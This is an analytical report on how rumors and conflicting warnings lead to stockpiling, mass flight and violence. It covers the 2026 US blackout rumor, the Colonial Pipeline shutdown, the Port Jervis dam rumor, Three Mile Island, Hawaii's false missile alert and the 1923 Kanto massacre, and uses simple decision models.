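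Some of what followed was disinformation, and at least part of it had a commercial motive. Briceño (2026), in *No evidence that a U.S. blackout is expected Nov. 17*, examined a TikTok video of 14 November in which President Trump appeared to stand in the White House briefing room and announce a 90-day blackout. The video was altered footage of a 9 November news conference at which he said no such thing. The account that posted it was urging viewers to buy cryptocurrency before the blackout. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) debunked a fake Truth Social post in which the president told people to store 90 days of food and water. Both fakes relied on the credibility of the president, who might be expected to announce a blackout.

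Several real outages followed. Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Chase customers had trouble moving money, and Apple Pay and an internal network at the National Security Agency went down. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told lawmakers on 18 November that these were separate maintenance and technical problems, but many people thought they were connected. Whitney Phillips, who studies information politics at the University of Oregon, explained that uncertainty leads people to connect unrelated events (Black Enterprise, *Americans Stockpile Emergency Supplies Amid Wave Of Tech Outages*, 2026, citing *The Washington Post*). One Spanish-language post claimed that the blackout had already begun.

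The buying began more than two weeks before Microsoft's failure, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Britain and the Pentagon told people to get ready in October*, so the outages did not set it off. David Bellinger, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, had told clients roughly that they did. Costco's finance chief dated the stronger sales of rice, canned goods, water, generators and batteries to the end of October. Survival Frog, an online seller of emergency supplies, reported that sales between 27 October and 16 November were up 450% on the preceding weeks. In the four weeks to 1 November, sales of water purification tablets were already 154% above the previous year, and those of disinfecting wipes 72%, according to data from the research firm Circana quoted in CBS News' *Consumers stock their doomsday pantries as tech outages cause jitters*.

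The outages, the faked video and most of the official denials all came after that. Late October fits the 90-day report much better. It also fits the British government's preparedness campaign, which began on 22 October and which American social media users took as another sign. The Circana figures can't separate these causes, because a comparison with the previous year doesn't show which of the four weeks the rise began in.

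It is unclear how large the rush was. By 15 November, 21 of the 26 expensive generators on Costco's website had sold out, but we don't know how many of each Costco had in stock. The 450% growth figure comes from the chief executive of Survival Frog, a specialist firm. ConsumerAffairs' *Panic buying hits Costco as technology outages fuel fears of widespread disruptions* cites Costco's October sales, which rose 8.1% on the year before, as evidence of a surge. Lichtenberg is right to disagree, since Costco had been growing at that pace for the first nine weeks of its financial year. Mizuho estimates that growth then rose to 11% or 12% from the last week of October, though holiday shopping may account for part of this.

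Analysts at RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, judged the effect small. Steven Shemesh said Walmart was selling more soup, water and ready-to-eat food, but not enough to matter to a company of its size. His colleague Nik Modi called the trend a "modest tailwind" for a few kinds of product. In The Straits Times' *‘Doomsday prepping’ spikes in US as tech outages drive shopper paranoia* (2026), Modi distinguished the "deliberate accumulation" of that autumn from "true panic buying". He thought a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could turn deliberate accumulation into panic buying within days.

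Most of this was not a run by the definition used here, because the shoppers in KJZZ's *Being a prepper once came with a stigma* (2026) talk about what might happen to the grid and hardly at all about what other shoppers might do. Teri Brown, who lives near Denver, had begun storing food and water a couple of months earlier because she worried about a grid failure, artificial intelligence and political unrest. There were some signs that shoppers were also reacting to one another. A popular maker of preparedness videos filmed the last few boxes of generators in a Utah Costco, and a radio that another had recommended sold out on Amazon in two days. Pictures of a nearly bare shelf raise every viewer's estimate of q. But trucks kept arriving and the rumored date was weeks away, so people could spread out their purchases and shops could restock between them. In a real failure, deliveries would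 stop and shoppers would have no advance notice.

A similar rumor spread in Britain, where Facebook posts warned that a "critical fault" in the grid would cut power across large parts of the country from 4 p.m. on Thursday 19 November. National Grid said on 16 November that it expected no outage. The Journal (2026) suggests two sources for the story: the government's October campaign and a BBC article of 7 November about plans for a "black sky" event, a very long and widespread power failure. It describes many frightening posts but no rush on the shops.

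In Cebu, in the Philippines, a rumor about power cuts led some residents to hoard supplies. By April 2026, posts were claiming that rotating cuts would last three to six months, and a crisis in the Middle East made energy supply problems believable. SunStar reports that AI-generated posts made to look like news had become a common source of such claims, and that one Facebook post drew more than 178,000 views. Two local power companies denied the story, but some residents had already bought power banks, generators and solar lights. One family spent 10,000 pesos on solar lights and gas, and a commenter claimed to have bought seven generators and eight solar panels. These are anecdotes, and without sales figures they don't show how many people acted on the rumor.

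### When the shortage is real

The Colonial Pipeline shutdown in May 2021 differs from all of these cases because the supply actually stopped. The pipeline carries close to half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Its operator shut it down on 7 May, after criminals encrypted the company's business computers, and restarted it on 12 May. Drivers across the Southeast queued to fill their tanks, some also filled spare containers, and thousands of stations ran out of fuel.

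A driver who filled up on 8 May was taking a sensible precaution against a real interruption, not acting on a false rumor, because nobody knew how long the line would stay shut. But this precaution alone can empty the stations. Suppose that a full tank lasts ten days and that drivers normally refill when they are down to a quarter. About two thirds of cars are then less than three quarters full at any time. If all of those drivers top up on the same day, they will buy an average of half a tank each, which adds up to more than three days' normal sales for the whole fleet. This happens even though no driver buys more than the tank holds and the total amount of driving stays the same.

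It is hard to say how much of the 2021 shortage came from lost supply and how much from drivers topping up. Some Florida stations ran out even though most of the state's fuel arrives by ship and was unaffected by the shutdown, which suggests that topping up contributed. This evidence is limited because part of northern Florida depends on fuel trucked in from neighboring states that the pipeline serves.

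The two kinds of shortage call for different messages. Japanese officials could truthfully say that there was plenty of toilet paper. In the Colonial case, anyone speaking truthfully could say only that the shortage would be brief, and a driver who believed this still needed fuel that week, as did all the others. After a wide infrastructure failure, most shortages would start like Colonial's, with a real loss of supply that rumor and expectation then make worse.

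### Is it "panic buying"?

Many psychologists dislike the phrase "panic buying", for reasons similar to those that made disaster researchers doubt panic in general. Ntontis, Vestergren and colleagues (2022), in *Is it really “panic buying”?*, argue that the phrase blames empty shelves on irrational behavior that few shoppers show. They cite an analysis of British shopping at the start of the pandemic, in which only 3% of shoppers bought excessive amounts of pasta. Much of the shortage arose because many people each bought slightly more than usual, often to make fewer trips, and supermarkets kept little in reserve because they relied on frequent deliveries.

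In May 2020, researchers interviewed 23 people in England and Scotland about their own shopping. They used the phrase "panic buying" in only one question, so that they could see how people used it unprompted. Participants often said "panic", but they usually meant bare shelves, worry, or stocking up. They said they bought more so they could go out less, prepare for a longer stay at home, or be safe in case others cleared the shops.

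We can't judge how common each reason was from 23 volunteers, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, and people asked about their own conduct tend to describe it as sensible. One participant said, though, that other shoppers had gone into "selfish mode". If most people see their own purchases as preparation and everyone else's as panic, they will overestimate the coming rush, as the doubters in Japan seem to have done. Ntontis and colleagues warn that talk of panic buying can therefore help cause the buying it describes.

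If each of the town's 10,000 households buys three units on the first day, the shops are empty by evening, even though each household has bought exactly what it needs until the truck comes. The shelves would look the same after a frenzy, so empty shelves are poor evidence of the buyers' state of mind.

The objection to the word "panic" has limits, though. A survey of Britain and Ireland that Ntontis and colleagues cite found more stockpiling among people who were distressed, sensitive to threats or mistrustful of others, so emotion did play some part. It also found more stockpiling among people with higher incomes. Even sensible purchases by people who can afford a week's food in one trip leave less for those who can't. "Run" is a better word than "panic" because it describes what buyers expect of each other, not their emotional state.

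Some psychologists also doubt that game theory explains enough. Ntontis and colleagues report Taylor's objection that it doesn't explain why people strip the shops of some products and leave others alone. The condition q × L > c explains part of this pattern. Toilet paper keeps forever, the household will use it eventually, and nothing replaces it well, so buying early costs little and running out is unpleasant. But the same is true of soap and salt, so the condition doesn't explain why a crowd buys up one product and ignores another. To settle on the same product, people need a signal that everyone else has also seen, such as a rumor that names it.

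The timing of a purchase matters at least as much as the buyer's reasons. Buying three days of food before a blackout, from a shop that restocks overnight, leaves no one short, but buying it on the first evening of the blackout depletes stock that nobody is replacing. A household that already has three days of food can also stay out of the queue when the power fails, because it can wait for the next delivery. The Americans who stocked up because of a false rumor in 2026 may therefore have made a run on shops in the next real failure a little less likely, if they still have the food by then.

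## How rumor and conflicting warnings cause flight

Some people who hear a rumor that a dam has burst upstream leave before they know whether it is true, because waiting could kill them. A household with three days of food, by contrast, can wait to find out whether a rumored shortage is real.

### How people decide to leave

Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, describe how people typically make this decision, drawing on decades of research into floods, hurricanes, eruptions and chemical accidents. People first notice something: the hazard itself, a neighbor packing a car, or a warning. A warning has no effect on people who don't receive it or can't understand it. In Saragosa, Texas, tornado warnings on an English-language radio station missed residents who listened to Spanish stations. Those who do take in the warning then face five questions:

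- Is there a real threat?
- Do I need to protect myself?
- What could I do?
- Which option is best?
- Do I need to do it now?

Anyone who can't answer one of these questions looks for more information before going on to the next, usually from a different source and through a different channel. People may contact many others over minutes or hours to confirm a warning. The difficulty of leaving matters most at the last two questions. Leaving takes money, transport and somewhere to go, so people often put it off, sometimes until the roads are no longer safe.

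Lindell and Perry acknowledge that few people go through every step of their model in order, and are unsure whether the perceptions in it explain enough of what people do. The model is more useful for identifying where a decision can stall than for predicting who will leave.

When communication fails, people struggle to confirm what they have heard. Phone lines can be so overloaded after a disaster that callers can't get through for hours or days, and the radio station may be off the air. People then have to ask their neighbors, who may all have heard the rumor from the same person, so three matching reports can come from a single mistake. Families who are apart also tend to stay put until they reunite or agree where to meet, which takes much longer without phones.

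According to research reviewed in *Tale of Seven Alerts* (Lambropoulos, Yousefvand and Mandayam, 2021), people who can't confirm a warning may dismiss it. Others travel to find out more. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, some Puerto Ricans went to less damaged areas to get a phone signal. Whether people stay or leave depends a lot on how soon they think the danger will arrive.

### The dam-break rumor in Port Jervis

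On 19 August 1955, a flood covered much of Port Jervis, a city of about 9,000 people on the Delaware River in New York State. Late the next evening, a false rumor spread that the Wallenpaupack Dam, about 35 miles away in Pennsylvania, had broken. Residents had heard similar rumors throughout the flood. At around 11:15 p.m. a fire truck drove through the streets with its siren on, announcing the break over a loudspeaker. Officials began denying the rumor about 25 minutes later.

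Three researchers arrived five days after the rumor to interview the heads of the police, fire and civil defense services. *The Effects of a Threatening Rumor on a Disaster-Stricken Community* (Danzig, Thayer and Galanter, 1958) reports the study that followed. Interviewers asked 107 residents, drawn at random from the city directory, what they had heard, believed and done. Finding the selected residents took longer than interviewing whoever was at home, but it reduced bias. The study also included a separate sample from the flooded district.

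Of the 107 residents interviewed, 78 heard the rumor before any denial, and 26 of them fled. That is a third of that group and 24% of the whole sample. With so few interviews, the true share for the city could be from about 16% to 32%. The police chief's estimate of 2,500 to 3,000 people is close to the top of that range.

Whether people fled after hearing the rumor that the dam had broken depended mainly on where they lived. In the area that had just flooded, 23 of the 41 people who heard it left, compared with 3 of 37 elsewhere. Only eight of the 78 never believed the rumor, so disbelief does not explain the difference. People on higher ground often believed it but doubted that the water would reach them.

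People who heard the rumor from an official were no more likely to flee than others, and neither were people who were advised to leave. The finding about officials is weak, though, because only 20 of the 106 warnings people remembered came from them. Many people who heard the news from a neighbor had probably also heard the siren.

Of the 78 people who heard the rumor, 33 tried to check it before deciding whether to flee, mostly with an official source. They used the telephone, the radio and face-to-face contact about equally. Some turned on the local radio station but heard nothing, because it did not return to the air until after midnight. Of the 26 people who fled, 21 left as soon as they first heard the rumor. Another 17 were preparing to leave when a denial stopped them. If the fire trucks and radio had been out of action, these 17 would presumably have fled too, raising the share who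 fled from a third to more than half.

The denials were less effective once people had left. Only six of the 26 turned back after the first one, and 13 waited until they had heard at least three.

### When it makes sense to flee from a false rumor

Danzig and colleagues explain the slow return by comparing the consequences of two mistakes. People who disbelieve a true denial lose a night at home, but they may drown if they disbelieve a true warning. The same comparison shows when people should leave without checking.

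Let p be a household's estimate of the chance that the rumor is true, C the cost of leaving, and L the loss if the water catches them at home. Let d be the chance that, if the rumor is true, the water arrives while they are still checking. Leaving now costs C either way. Waiting costs nothing if the rumor is false. If it is true, the household either suffers L or gets away late at cost C, so the expected cost of waiting is

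p × [d × L + (1 − d) × C]

The household should leave at once if this is more than C. Suppose L is 1,000 times C for a family by the river, and d is one quarter. That family should leave even if it thinks the rumor has only about a 1 in 250 chance of being true. For a family uphill, a burst dam might mean only a few days cut off from the shops, so suppose L is 20 times C. With the same d, that family should wait unless it puts the chance above about 17%. These figures are invented, but they show how two families can believe a rumor equally, and one can be right to leave while the other is right to wait.

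The calculation only holds if people can get an answer by checking. If the phones and radio are dead, a family that waits an hour learns nothing and has an hour less to escape. Fleeing a fast-moving danger is therefore more reasonable when people can't check. A rumor about who caused a blackout gives people no deadline and no particular place to get away from, which may be why the many Spaniards who suspected an attack during the 2025 blackout stayed where they were.

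This reasoning can justify too much, because almost any rumor seems worth fleeing if L is large enough. Leaving is also harder for a hospital patient than for a family with a car and relatives inland, and it gets harder for everyone when the roads fill up.

### Conflicting warnings at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, about ten miles from Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, partly melted down. People received plenty of official information, but it conflicted. According to Fabrikant's *The Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1982), two days later officials in Washington mistook a radiation reading from above the plant's stack for one taken off the site and called for an immediate evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh refused to act without better proof. He then advised everyone within ten miles to stay indoors, and pregnant women and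 preschool children within five miles to leave. News reports also described plans to move 200,000 to 300,000 people, which nobody carried out, and a possible hydrogen explosion, a fear that experts later discredited.

The advice to leave applied to only about 3,500 people. A telephone survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that 144,000 people within 15 miles had left: 60% of those within five miles, 44% of those between five and ten, and 32% of those between ten and 15. Nearly all of them were part of a shadow evacuation, in which people leave without an official warning telling them to. A bank teller in Shrewsbury, 40 miles from the plant, remembered customers withdrawing cash with their cars already packed.

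In the survey, more than four in five of those who left cited confusing information as one of their reasons. People may have found this easier to say afterwards than that they had been frightened, but it is consistent with the timing, since most left after the contradictory announcements of 30 March. A clear message might have reduced the shadow evacuation but would not have prevented it entirely, because people near a damaged reactor had reason to leave whatever the governor said.

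The radiation turned out to be slight. Fabrikant cites a government estimate that it would cause about one cancer death among the two million people within 50 miles, in addition to the roughly 325,000 expected anyway. Nobody had this estimate on 30 March, when even the plant's managers did not know how bad the damage was.

### Bangalore and Hawaii

In August 2012, thousands of people from northeastern India fled Bangalore, in the south of the country, because text messages and online posts claimed that Muslims would take revenge on them there once Ramadan ended. The rumor followed fighting between Bodos and Muslims in the northeastern state of Assam, which had displaced about 400,000 people. The predicted mass attack never came, but around 30,000 people left Bangalore within a few days, according to press reports that relied largely on train tickets.

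The rumor had some basis, since assailants had beaten northeasterners in Pune earlier that month. State ministers went to Bangalore's main station to ask people to stay, while the railway added special trains to Assam. The trains met a need, but they may also have seemed to confirm that staying was dangerous. Phones worked throughout, and worried parents used them to call their children home. Mass flight can therefore happen without a loss of communication, and a working network can speed it up.

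At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's state emergency agency sent a false alert to phones across the state, warning that a ballistic missile was on its way, telling people to seek shelter, and adding that this was not a drill. The employee who sent it during an exercise later said he had mistaken the exercise for a real attack. The agency posted a denial on Twitter after 13 minutes but took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones.

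People hid in bathrooms and garages, called relatives to say goodbye, and in at least one case lowered children into a storm drain. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention examined about 5,900 tweets from those 38 minutes. Many users passed on the alert, asked whether it was real, or described their fear. Afterwards, many complained that they had not known what to do. The tweets can't show what share of Hawaii's 1.4 million residents took shelter, but they do show that people looked for a second source even though the first was official. A missile from North Korea would have taken about 20 minutes to arrive, so some people realized the alert was false when nothing happened. A few people in Port Jervis had also felt safe only when the water didn't arrive.

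### The harms of leaving and of staying

A shadow evacuation can harm the people in most danger by slowing their escape. A blog at Government Technology, a magazine for public officials, argues against larger evacuation zones around nuclear plants because the more people leave at once, the longer those closest to the plant spend in traffic. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, argues from Three Mile Island that people well beyond ten miles will leave anyway, so a plan that covers only ten miles prepares for too few cars. A planner can act on both arguments by ordering a small area to leave and preparing for traffic from a much larger one.

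Leaving can also be more dangerous than staying. In September 2005, more than two million people left the Houston area and the Texas coast ahead of Hurricane Rita, many from places outside the official evacuation zones. Traffic stood still for hours in extreme heat, and about 100 people died during the evacuation, far more than the storm killed. One bus fire killed 23 nursing-home residents. Evacuees can strain the towns they reach, since a town without power may have little water or fuel to spare. That strain was slight at Three Mile Island, where most evacuees stayed with friends or relatives and the official shelter held fewer than 200 people.

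Staying when a warning is true can be far worse than fleeing needlessly. In May 1889, telegraph messages warned Johnstown, Pennsylvania, that a dam upstream might give way. Few people acted on the messages, because they had heard such warnings in previous years and the dam had always held. The dam broke, and the flood killed more than 2,200 people.

False alarms may make this mistake more likely. Lambropoulos and colleagues describe research in which repeated false alarms reduce trust, and note that phone users can switch off many kinds of alert. But this effect is not inevitable. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found in 1998 that an unnecessary hurricane evacuation had little influence on whether residents of the Carolinas left for the next storm. People may forgive a false alarm if they can see that the danger was real and the storm turned away.

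### Whether flight leads to conflict

In Port Jervis, nobody in the random sample fled alone, and more than a third of those who heard the rumor tried to help others by warning them, calming them or checking the report for them. Some people did abandon others, including a councilman and his wife who left their elderly lodgers to fend for themselves. But neither Port Jervis nor Three Mile Island is known for fighting between those who fled and the communities that took them in.

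Conflict seems more likely where the receiving town fears the arrivals. Three days after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, police from the suburb of Gretna blocked a bridge out of New Orleans and turned back people on foot, firing shots over their heads. The police chief said that letting them across would have left his town looted and burned. Residents of an isolated town who have heard about armed gangs could also mistake a column of strangers for a threat, much as French villagers expected brigands in 1789.

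Research on whether refugees raise the risk of conflict gives mixed results. Idean Salehyan and Kristian Gleditsch found in 2006 that countries hosting refugees from neighboring states had a higher risk of civil war. In 2021, Yang-Yang Zhou and Andrew Shaver compared areas within countries and found no evidence that hosting refugees made new conflict more likely. Both studies concern people who fled abroad, often because of war and for years, so neither can show what would happen when city dwellers arrive in a nearby town that has also lost power. The evacuations described here don't show this either, because most people could go home within days or weeks to places that still had food and working services.

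## When rumor leads to violence

The worst known violence caused by fear of strangers after a disaster followed the earthquake that destroyed much of Tokyo and Yokohama on 1 September 1923. Over the next six days, Japanese civilians, soldiers and police killed hundreds of Koreans, and probably thousands, amid rumors that Koreans were attacking survivors. *殺傷事件の発生* ("The outbreak of killings"), a chapter of a disaster report for Japan's Cabinet Office, finds no other natural disaster in Japanese history that led people to kill on this scale.

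### The Kanto massacre

The earthquake struck at 11:58 a.m., as households were cooking lunch, and the fires that followed did most of the damage. More than 100,000 people died. Tokyo lost its main telephone and telegraph offices and most of its newspaper plants, and regular radio broadcasting had not yet begun in Japan. Accounts differ on how long the city went without a newspaper. Denawa's *Behind the Accounts of the Great Kanto Earthquake of 1923* dates the first newspaper after the earthquake to 12 September. But Shinoda and Arai's *Record of the 1923 Kanto Earthquake in the Northwest of Saitama Prefecture* (2022) cites a local history in which one paper, the Nichinichi, escaped damage and printed the rumors in a special edition without checking them.

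The Tokyo police later dated the first rumors to about 1 p.m., an hour after the earthquake. Nakamori (2020), in *災害流言の展開とその特性* ("How disaster rumors develop"), lists claims that Mount Fuji had erupted, that the whole region was under water and that leading politicians were dead. The deadliest rumors claimed that Koreans were setting fires, throwing bombs and poisoning wells. Japan had annexed Korea in 1910 and suppressed an independence movement there in 1919, and Nakamori thinks many Japanese half expected revenge. The arson rumor also gave people an explanation for why so much of the city was burning. Vigilantes brought one Korean to a police station on suspicion of carrying explosives and poison, which turned out to be sugar.

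On 2 September the government declared martial law, and the head of the Home Ministry's police bureau wrote a message to every prefectural governor. He stated as fact that Koreans were exploiting the disaster to start fires and that some in Tokyo had bombs and were spreading oil. He told the governors to watch Koreans closely and control them strictly. The ministry had no working line to the provinces, so a rider carried the text to a naval wireless station at Funabashi, about 20 kilometers to the east. The message had gone out by 8:15 the next morning. The ministry then sent similar messages to the police in colonial Korea and to the governor of Yamaguchi, whom it told to stop suspicious Koreans from landing. The texts and times appear in *関東大震災人権救済申立事件調査報告書* (2003), an investigation by the Japan Federation of Bar Associations, which urged the government to apologize.

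Closer to Tokyo, the warning traveled faster by messenger and telephone. An official from neighboring Saitama prefecture returned from talks at the ministry at about 5 p.m. on 2 September, and the prefecture telephoned its district offices. The offices told towns and villages to guard against violent Koreans with the help of army reservists, firemen and youth groups. By the night of 3 September, villagers were standing guard with swords and spears. That November, a court in Urawa, the prefectural capital, found that the prefecture had had no way to check the story and had sent the notice in case it was true.

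Vigilante groups formed in nearly every neighborhood that had not burned. By 20 October, Tokyo and its suburbs had 1,584 groups, the largest with 750 members. They set up checkpoints and questioned everyone who passed, often judging people by their speech. One survivor, interviewed in old age, remembered having to read a Japanese text aloud. In the Saitama town of Menuma, vigilantes killed a Japanese man from Akita because they mistook his northern accent for a Korean one. The Justice Ministry listed 58 Japanese whom civilians had killed by mistake, but the killers of at least one knew he was Japanese and attacked him for hiding Koreans.

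Soldiers and police killed people too. The army's list records 11 incidents in which troops killed 53 Koreans. On the afternoon of 3 September, three soldiers and five policemen were escorting about 30 Koreans near Tokyo's Eitai Bridge when the prisoners tried to escape. The soldiers shot 17 who had jumped into the river, while refugees and police beat others to death. The largest killing took place the same day in Oshima, on the city's eastern edge, where soldiers, police and a crowd met about 200 detainees, all of whom were killed. The army recorded them as Koreans, but they were probably Chinese laborers. On 7 November the prime minister and four of his ministers privately decided to conceal the case completely.

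The Cabinet Office chapter argues that seeing soldiers use force against Koreans must have persuaded onlookers that the rumors were true. People who might have doubted the rumors when they heard them from neighbors now saw the army acting on them.

Some of the worst attacks happened where the earthquake had done almost no damage. Shinoda and Arai traced events town by town in northwestern Saitama, where at most 0.02% of houses had collapsed. On 4 September, police there tried to move Koreans by truck into neighboring Gunma Prefecture, but vigilantes at the border refused to let them through. The trucks turned back, and crowds attacked them on the road. About 3,000 people gathered at the police station in Honjo, where the attackers killed more than 40 Koreans overnight. On 6 September, a crowd angry with the station's chief brought oil and tried to burn the building down.

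In Yorii, another town in the area, everybody knew Gu Hak-yeong, a Korean candy seller, and nobody thought him dangerous. He asked the police for protection on 5 September. The following night, men from a neighboring village dragged him out of the police station and killed him.

Officials began to retract the story as early as 3 September, but the correction reached some places later than others. The Tokyo police handed out 30,000 leaflets on 4 September telling people not to harm Koreans. On 5 September, one district office in Saitama was still telling its staff to be on guard against Koreans, and it did not tell towns that the rumor was groundless until the 6th. The killings largely stopped soon afterwards.

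### Why the death tolls differ

Estimates of the number of Koreans killed range from 233 to more than 6,600. The figures below come from the Cabinet Office chapter and a companion piece in the same report, *殺傷事件の検証* ("Examining the killings").

| Count | Koreans killed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Ministry, 15 November 1923 | 233 | Killings by civilians that led to charges |
| Home Ministry, 22 October 1923 | about 248 | Deaths the ministry had recorded |
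| Colonial government's staff in Tokyo, late 1923 | about 813 | Their own confidential estimate |
| Korean relief group, end of October 1923 | 2,613 | Interim list of places and numbers |
| Korean newspaper in Shanghai, 5 December 1923 | 6,661 | The relief group's reported final count |

The lowest figure reflects decisions about whom to prosecute. In September, officials agreed to arrest only the most conspicuous offenders but to be strict with anyone who had defied the police. Prosecutors charged 367 people over 53 attacks, and more than half of the victims had died under escort or in police custody. In Kanagawa, the prefecture that includes Yokohama, the charges covered two Korean deaths, while the relief group's interim list had more than 1,100. The police there had almost stopped functioning, so few cases could reach court.

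The highest and best-known figure also has weaknesses. It includes 1,795 people in Kanagawa whose bodies the investigators could not find, and 2,256 late additions for which only a prefecture is named. The historian Yamada Shoji could not establish where the late additions came from, and thought the Saitama count fitted other evidence better without them. Subtracting both groups leaves 2,610, almost exactly the interim figure, so more than half of the highest figure rests on deaths that nobody tied to a body or a particular place. The true toll may be higher than 2,610, because killers burned or hid some bodies and the relief group worked without official help.

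The Cabinet Office chapter estimates that killings accounted for one to several percent of all deaths in the disaster. With about 100,000 dead, that means at least 1,000 victims, including Chinese and Japanese. A later comparison of four Chinese lists found 656 Chinese dead and 11 missing. The Japanese government has repeatedly said that it has no archives that would let it fully verify the events, according to The Korea Times (2023). However, surviving army and ministry records establish hundreds of deaths and the role soldiers and police played in them.

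### Who started the rumors

Historians have long disagreed about whether officials invented the rumors or picked them up from the public. Hasegawa (2022), in *The 8 p.m. Battle Cry*, names Kang Tŏk-sang and Saitō Hideo on one side and Matsuo Takayoshi, who thought the rumors arose among ordinary people, on the other. Saitō argued in 1958 that the police had rounded up Koreans as a precaution and that people who saw the arrests concluded that Koreans must have done something, so the rumors could have started without anyone lying. Both sides agree that the state did much to spread the rumors afterwards.

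Hasegawa presents the strongest evidence that some of the rumors were spread deliberately. Senior officials remembered the Rice Riots of 1918 and feared that hungry survivors would turn on the government. The Tokyo police recorded a decision at 3 p.m. on 2 September to mount a "grand propaganda operation", and the police chief later praised his "propaganda forces" for preventing riots. That same evening, a policeman in the plaza outside the Imperial Palace told refugees to expect a Korean attack at 8 p.m. Other men went through the crowd asking everyone to shout together when the attackers came. At about eight the crowd roared. Moments later a uniformed officer arrived, called the rumors baseless and threatened to arrest anyone who shouted again. Hasegawa interprets this as a staged exercise in crowd control.

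The scene in the plaza comes mainly from a shop owner's memoir and a student's account. A simpler explanation is that one policeman may have passed on a story he believed and another may have denied it, without any plan. The propaganda decision also came a day after the first recorded rumors, so it cannot explain how they began. Some officials were frightened themselves. The naval officer in charge at Funabashi radioed for help against Korean forces that did not exist, and had to explain his mistake to investigators.

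Some government officials probably believed the story, and others probably knew it was false. *流言蜚語と都市* ("Rumor and the city"), another chapter of the Cabinet Office report, points out that the first rumor is likely to remain untraceable, because people seldom recognize a rumor while they are passing it on and don't like to talk about it later.

The massacre is often blamed on the destruction of telephones and presses, and many Japanese writers have argued that radio would have prevented it. They point to the Niigata earthquake of 1964, when radio kept people well informed. Nakamori disagrees, because several channels survived in 1923: wireless stations at Funabashi and Manazuru, ships in Yokohama harbor, and some police and railway lines. People used these channels to send the rumors across the country, and newspapers elsewhere printed them. He expects radio stations would have broadcast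 the rumors too, because they would have been equally unable to check them.

This argument is persuasive for the first two days, when the government itself was spreading the false claim. On 5 and 6 September, though, radio could have carried the denial to every village at once, including those where crowds were still killing people. Radio would probably have made the massacre both start and end sooner, and nobody can say which effect would have been larger.

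### Three explanations for rumor-driven attacks

The political scientist Barry Posen gave one explanation in 1993, with the breakup of Yugoslavia in mind. When a state collapses, each group has to protect itself, and its neighbors can't tell whether it is arming for defense or attack. If striking first gives a large advantage, even a group that wants peace may attack out of fear.

Suppose two villages have lost contact with the government. A village that the other attacks by surprise suffers a loss of 100, one that attacks first suffers a loss of 30, and both lose nothing if they stay at peace. If p is the chance that the other village is about to attack, striking first is the less costly choice when

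100 × p > 30

or when p is above 30%. A rumor that raises p from 5% to 20% is not enough by itself. But the village may then reason that its neighbors have heard the rumor too, expect it to panic, and are thinking of attacking first. This second-order belief can push p over the threshold although neither side wants to fight. Good defenses make an attack less likely. If a wall and a night watch cut the loss from a surprise attack to 40, striking first makes sense only when p is above 75%.

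Posen's account helps explain the checkpoints of 1923, because the vigilantes believed an armed force was coming. It does not fit the rest of the massacre well. Koreans had no army and no plan, so the two sides were not arming against each other. And the people crowds killed in Honjo police station were already prisoners and could not have struck first.

Donald Horowitz's explanation fits those killings better. He compared about 150 riots around the world for *The Deadly Ethnic Riot* (2001) and found that the rumors before them often accused the future victims of secret aggression, such as poisoning water or assembling an army. Such a rumor makes violence seem like justified self-defense. It can also make people think they will go unpunished, particularly if it suggests that the authorities approve. Before the pogroms of 1881 in the Russian Empire, people spread a false rumor that the new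 tsar had ordered them to beat the Jews. In Saitama the prefecture really had asked citizens to stand guard, and some of them evidently took this as permission to kill.

Permission matters because few people want to be the first to attack. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change in how many others people wait for can determine whether a crowd attacks. Suppose one person in a crowd of 100 will attack whatever happens, a second will join after one person has attacked, a third after two have, and so on. All 100 end up attacking. If the second person waits for two others instead of one, the first person attacks alone, although the two crowds hold almost the same views. If a notice from the village office then makes everyone willing to join with one fewer companion, the whole second crowd attacks as well.

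Paul Brass, who studied Hindu-Muslim violence in northern India for decades, thought that accounts like these made riots look too spontaneous. In towns with repeated riots, he found what he called "institutionalized riot systems", in which certain people keep tension alive between riots by publicizing every quarrel as an insult to the community. When a riot would be useful, often around an election, others spread inflammatory stories and bring men onto the street. If he is right, much of what looks like rumor begins as disinformation. Rwanda's hate radio spread disinformation on a far larger scale in 1994. Brass thought the important question about a rumor was who had the organization to turn it into an attack.

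Brass's evidence comes from places where riots recur. It is also easier to identify organizers after a riot than to show that the riot would not have happened without them. Japan in 1923 had no comparable network of people who regularly organized attacks on Koreans, but it had reservist associations, fire brigades and youth groups, whose members already knew one another and could be on the street within hours.

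*Rumor Dynamics in Ethnic Violence* (2009), by Ravi Bhavnani, Michael Findley and James Kuklinski, uses a computer simulation to examine how rumor might lead to violence. In this agent-based model, each simulated person has a starting belief about a hostile rumor and follows set rules of behavior. These people interact many times and influence how strongly the others believe the rumor. The researchers can change the starting conditions and see when the rumor survives, when people come to agree on it, and when violence follows.

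In the simulation, a rumor's survival and an outbreak of violence are separate outcomes. A rumor can survive for a long time among a few convinced people, or among many who half believe it, without enough of them being ready to act. This helps explain why so many hostile rumors don't lead to violence. But a simulation shows only what follows from its rules, so it can't show how often real rumors end in violence.

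### Whether rumor causes violence or excuses it

The best-known figure on rumor and violence comes from the Kerner Commission, which President Johnson set up to investigate the US riots of 1967. Most of them began in Black neighborhoods after an incident with the police. The Commission reported in 1968 that rumors had significantly aggravated tension and disorder in more than 65% of the disorders it studied. It examined only about two dozen closely, so this probably means around 16 cases. The Commission thought rumor had turned incidents into riots in Tampa and New Haven, but had mainly made riots harder to stop elsewhere.

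Terry Ann Knopf, a researcher on racial violence, criticized this approach in *Rumors, Race and Riots* (1975). In her account, Black and white Americans already held hostile beliefs about each other, based partly on experience. A rumor tied those beliefs to a particular event. It confirmed what people thought and made them angrier, but it could not have caused a riot in a city without that history.

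In July 1967, police in Newark arrested and beat a Black taxi driver, John Smith, and residents saw officers drag him into the station. A rumor spread that he had died, and a crowd gathered there. Smith was alive, but residents had complained about the police for years, and an accurate report of the beating might have drawn the same crowd.

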